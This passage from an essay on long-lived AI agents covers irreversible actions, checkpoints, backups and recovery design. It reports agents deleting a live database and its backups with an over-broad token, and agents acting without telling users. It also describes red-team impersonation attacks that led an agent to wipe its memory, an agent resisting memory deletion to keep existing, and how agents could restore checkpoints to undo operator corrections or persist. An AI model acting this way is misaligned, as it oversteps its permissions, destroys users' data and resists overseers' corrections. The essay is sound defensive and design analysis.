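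Some models already seem to respond to whether an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tests 13 agents whose tools return incomplete results. Some of them acted more often when the action could be undone, and in one version of the test, four did so by 21 to 44 percentage points. But acting more readily is reasonable only if the user hears about the action and can reverse it in time. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

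The order of events matters more when an action can't be undone. In the same work, Qwen3.5-27B often mentioned a second matching record only after making an irreversible cancellation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which agents take an irreversible action and then announce they are declining the task. It also finds that the ability to hold back develops largely independently of the ability to solve tasks, so developers can't count on more capable models to acquire it without specific training. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available later, so it is worth asking questions early in a long task.

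This caution concerns the agent's effects on the world, not its own survival. The calculation above includes the harm to the customer and the burden of asking, but gives no weight to whether the agent keeps running. An agent that follows it should therefore be just as careful with the last action of a session as with the first. Caution also usually favors letting an operator interrupt. For example, the agent has little reason to resist being stopped before a payment, since the payment can still be made later, while money already paid may be lost.

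An agent's caution about irreversible effects can conflict with its willingness to be stopped or have its memory deleted. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database might leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish, so concern for the data could lead it to delay stopping. And if a model learned to avoid everything that can't be undone, it might apply the rule to the permanent deletion of its own memory. Training tasks that have the agent delete its own notes on request would counter that habit. Developers could add tasks in which an authorised person orders an immediate stop and the agent should report any risk and then comply. To check the result, they could ask the model to permanently delete its own notes and, in a matched test, a user's old files. A model that has learned caution about the world should ask for confirmation no more often before deleting its notes than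 before deleting the user's files.

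## Long-lived agents with access to their own infrastructure

If a coding agent breaks its sandbox ten minutes into a task, the developer can delete the sandbox and start again. An agent that has run for months also has memory, installed tools, scheduled jobs and unfinished business with other people, and every restore discards some of that.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes several agents of this kind that they ran in February 2026. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, lasting memory and a shell. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with a 20 GB disk, and could edit the text files that held its memory, daily logs and operating instructions. Even an instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to refine, because the agent at first kept answering the same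 emails. Restoring the agent to its first-day state would have erased those corrections.

### A mistake that someone finds five days later

Suppose an agent handles a small hotel's bookings, and a supervisor makes a checkpoint every midnight. At noon on Monday, the agent merges the records of two guests with the same surname. The manager notices at noon on Saturday. The last checkpoint without the error is from the start of Monday, so restoring it discards five and a half days of work. If the agent makes 40 correct entries a day, the hotel loses 220 of them. If the manager keeps the current state, the two guests' records stay merged.

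On average, a restore loses

w · (d + τ/2),

where w is the value of a day's work, d is the delay in days before somebody notices the error, and τ is the time between checkpoints. Hourly checkpoints would reduce the average loss only from 5.5 days' work to just over 5, but finding the error within a day would reduce it to 1.5. Faster checkpoints therefore help little with errors that people find late. A daily comparison of the records with the guests' own confirmations would help much more.

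The manager could also copy just the two guests' records from Monday's checkpoint and keep everything else. This works well if nothing else depends on those records. But the agent has been reading the merged record all week, and may have cancelled a room or changed a bill because of it. A full restore would remove those later entries, but the agent would also forget what it had promised other guests since Monday.

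By Saturday, the error is also in five checkpoints. If the supervisor kept only the last five, no clean copy would be left. According to Sprites' *Checkpoints*, an agent in one of Fly.io's sandboxes can read the last five checkpoints without restoring them, and the platform deletes older automatic checkpoints over time. In the hotel example, all five would contain the merged record, so the manager would need the sixth most recent. It would still exist if somebody had made it deliberately and not deleted it.

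Thinning out old checkpoints is cheaper than keeping them all. Seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly copies cover about a year with 23 checkpoints instead of 365. However, an error found after ten months could mean losing up to an extra month of work. Old copies also preserve data that people asked the hotel to delete, such as a former guest's passport number, which limits how long the hotel should keep them.

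### A deletion that reached the backups

An agent whose credentials reach the backups can delete them, which rules out even a restore that loses five days of data. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, seemed to have lost its data this way. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing.

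On the user's machine, the agent found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same request deleted the volume's backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, hadn't known that Railway kept those backups in the same volume, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The newest copy he could recover at that point was three months old. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that Crane also said Cursor's built-in rules and the project's rules had both failed to stop the agent.

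Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

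The first reports of a permanent loss were therefore wrong, but PocketOS had good reason to believe its data was unrecoverable. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent. Customers may need help to restore a backup that their own token can't destroy, and PocketOS waited about three days for its data.

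Railway has since changed the interface so that deletions take effect after 48 hours. That delay is enough if somebody notices at once, as PocketOS did. But the PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, 24 April, and under the new rule it would already have been final if nobody had noticed until Monday morning.

The token in this case gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project and environment, and a token for staging alone shouldn't have been able to delete the live volume. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous deletion once in 1,000 months, and a backup proves unusable one time in 100. If the agent can't delete the backup, the company permanently loses its data about once in 100,000 months. If one token can delete both the live data and the backup, the company loses its data once in 1,000 months, and adding more backups that the same token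 can delete doesn't help.

Backups that survive may still be incomplete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Checkpoints that nobody could reach

A checkpoint can become unreachable without anyone deleting it. In *Sprites become unusable when agents checkpoint*, Fly.io customer srobertson describes sandboxes that froze after about 45 minutes of heavy editing and compiling, often when Claude was making a checkpoint. Commands to list the checkpoints or open a console then hung or returned errors. Sometimes the sandbox came back without its data, and otherwise the customer had to destroy it.

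The customer first suspected the checkpoints, but later found a memory leak in the program under development. The leak explains the crashes, but a customer should still be able to restore a sandbox after a crash. The saved files may have been intact in Fly.io's storage, but the restore commands apparently needed a reply from the frozen sandbox. The customer asked for a harder reset that would bring back the latest checkpoint. One customer's report doesn't show how common the problem is, but an agent could easily write a program with a memory leak and lock itself out in the same way.

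### What the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did to themselves

Shapira and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the team's agents. The agents had unrestricted shell access and took messages from people other than their owners, contrary to OpenClaw's security advice. The results show what can go wrong in a loosely guarded system, but not how often it does.

One agent, Ash, ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually offered to reset its whole mail system, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and confirmed when Ash checked again. Ash then deleted the mail system from its machine and reported that the secret was gone.

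The email was still in the account on the provider's website, because Ash had deleted only its local set-up. Chris had to reinstall the mail system by hand, though a checkpoint would have made this unnecessary. Ash recognised that the step was drastic and asked before taking it, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over Chris's mail.

Other requests left behind programs that nobody had planned to keep. A researcher asked Ash to keep updating a timestamp in a file and to watch whether it went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. In a later test, Ash and a second agent, Flux, had instructions to reply to each other's messages. They talked for about an hour before ending the scheduled jobs that kept the conversation going. Flux had also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

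Restoring a checkpoint may not stop a runaway program. On a Sprite, a restore ends a script that the agent started by hand, but services defined on disk start again. A scheduled job saved in a file could likewise return after a restore to any checkpoint made since the job was created. The supervisor's restart limit wouldn't stop it, because nothing has crashed.

An earlier exchange between the agents had led their owner to think they were stuck in a loop and take Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. Stopping a long-lived agent on a false alarm does little harm only if the owner can pause it without losing its memory.

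Ash lost far more in an impersonation test. A researcher changed their display name on Discord, the chat service the agents used, to "Chris". In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. Ash apparently kept those files under version control, so someone could have restored them from the history, but an agent with a shell can delete that history too. Restoring the files also wouldn't teach Ash to check user IDs in new channels, so the same trick might work again.

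### Keeping the recovery layer out of the agent's reach

To survive an agent's mistakes, the supervisor, snapshots and backups need credentials that the agent doesn't hold and can't find on its disk. Having a separate server copy the agent's files is safer than having the agent send them, because the agent then needs no access to the backup store. If the agent has to send them, the store can make backups immutable, which means that new copies can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted before a fixed date. At least one copy should be off-site under a different account, so that no single token gives access to every copy.

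An immutable backup also preserves any errors in the data it copies, so the fixed date has to allow for the longest an error is likely to go unnoticed. In the hotel example, a three-day lock would protect only copies that already contained the merged record.

Somebody also has to test the restores, as Brown and Patterson advised for servers. Once a week, a program could rebuild the agent on a fresh machine, without credentials for outside services, and give it a few tasks with known answers. The test should assume the original machine doesn't respond, since that seems to have been the obstacle for the Fly.io customer. The tasks would quickly reveal missing tools, but they would reveal a false note about a guest only if one of them depended on it.

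To delete and rebuild a sandbox safely, *TenonAgent* follows a strict order that would also suit planned restarts of a long-lived agent:

1. It stops sending new actions to the sandbox and checks that nothing the agent still needs exists only in the sandbox's memory.
2. It copies the files in the designated folders to durable storage.
3. It saves a recovery record outside the sandbox that links those files to the agent's history and the base environment.
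4. Only then does it delete the sandbox.

If any of the first three steps fails, the system keeps the old sandbox. If rebuilding fails after the deletion, the system blocks the agent's next action and retries the rebuild from the record, so the agent never continues with only part of its state. The system makes these decisions using fixed rules, without a language model.

Many long-lived agents wouldn't meet these conditions, because they depend on a server or another program that keeps running between actions. The rules also require only that the saved state be complete, not that it be correct. If an agent has overwritten its notes with false ones, the system will save and rebuild the false notes.

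Permissions need different treatment from files, because a restored agent should have no permission that somebody has since withdrawn. In *Agent libOS*, a new copy of an agent started from a checkpoint gets at most

saved permissions ∩ current permissions,

and the system also removes permissions that have expired or that allow only a limited number of uses. Suppose Monday's checkpoint includes permission to issue refunds, and a manager withdraws it on Wednesday. A copy started from that checkpoint on Friday can't issue refunds. It also lacks any permission that the manager added on Thursday, which somebody has to grant again.

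*Agent libOS* reports no unauthorised effects in 33 test tasks, but the rule covers only permissions that the system controls. PocketOS's token was in a file, and any program that read the file could use the token. If an operator deletes such a file and a restore brings it back, the token will still work unless its issuer has cancelled it.

### Agents that make and restore their own checkpoints

Sprites lets an agent save and restore its own sandbox without outside coordination. This is useful because the agent knows when it is about to do something risky and can save just beforehand, rather than relying on a timer. For example, it can save the sandbox before reinstalling a project's packages and restore it if the installation fails. A restore ends all active sessions, so the harness should run outside the sandbox.

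The same commands can undo an operator's correction. Suppose an operator finds a false rule about refunds in an agent's memory on Tuesday and deletes it. On Wednesday the agent breaks its package manager and restores Monday's checkpoint, which brings the rule back. This agent was only trying to repair its tools, but one that objected to the correction could run the same command. An agent could also save a checkpoint of itself before a planned deletion of its memory, which would help it persist far more effectively than the decoys that the Mythos 5 agents used in their shared directory.

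A developer can limit this risk by giving the agent only some of the powers.

| Power | Use in repair | Risk | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a checkpoint | Save before a risky step | Fills the storage | Allow up to a limit |
| Read an old checkpoint | Find what changed | Recovers deleted secrets | Allow for project files |
| Restore tools and project files | Undo a failed installation | Discards a user's later edits | Allow, and log each restore |
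| Restore memory or instructions | Undo damage to notes | Reverses an operator's correction | Require the operator's approval |
| Delete checkpoints | Free storage | Removes the means of recovery | Reserve for the operator |

This division requires the developer to store memory and instructions separately from the tools. When only the tools are restored, the harness also has to give the agent a record of what was rolled back. The extra work is small and worth doing because it keeps the operator's corrections in place.

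### Whether an agent could come to treat a rollback as a loss

An agent that relies on months of memory might resist having that memory rolled back. This is a conjecture, but the earlier calculation for accidents suggests how it could happen. In that calculation, a restore lost 1 unit of value, and the expected loss from an accident was about 1.9 units. If a restore instead loses 30 units because it discards a month of memory, the expected loss rises to about 30.6 units.

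A rollback ordered by the operator would take the same 30 units. As with a shutdown, the agent has a reason to resist if this loss, multiplied by the chance that resistance works, exceeds the weight it gives to complying. This holds even if the agent values its memory only because it expects to do its work worse without it.

In one exchange in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash appears attached to its memory. Ash had named a researcher, Alex, in a public post without asking, and Alex, who wasn't Ash's owner, then demanded one concession after another. Ash removed researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its main memory file, saying that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". It kept refusing when another agent argued that losing memory is not the same as ceasing to exist.

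Within a week, Ash deleted all its memory files at the request of the researcher posing as Chris. So its earlier refusal didn't follow a fixed rule, and probably depended at least partly on who was asking. Refusing Alex was reasonable, because Alex had no authority over the file. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because Ash couldn't see the earlier conversations from the new channel. Shapira and colleagues use words such as "refused" only to describe the agents' visible behavior, and make no claims about inner experience.

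In a better test, a verified owner would order the rollback, and the experimenters would vary how useful the memory is for the remaining work. If agents resist only when the memory is useful, they are probably protecting their tasks. If they also resist losing useless memory, their behavior would be harder to explain as task protection.

Training could strengthen either tendency. An agent that starts every attempt with an empty memory has little to lose from a rollback, but if it kept its memory across a long series of tasks, losing that memory would lower its score. Developers who use such series to teach caution could include tasks in which the owner orders a rollback and the agent has to accept it.

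Letting the agent keep a short note about its unfinished work reduces the loss and helps the user. But an operator sometimes orders a rollback to remove something the agent has learned, such as the false rule about refunds. The operator then has to check that the note doesn't reintroduce the rule, and the agent has to accept losing something it may still consider useful.
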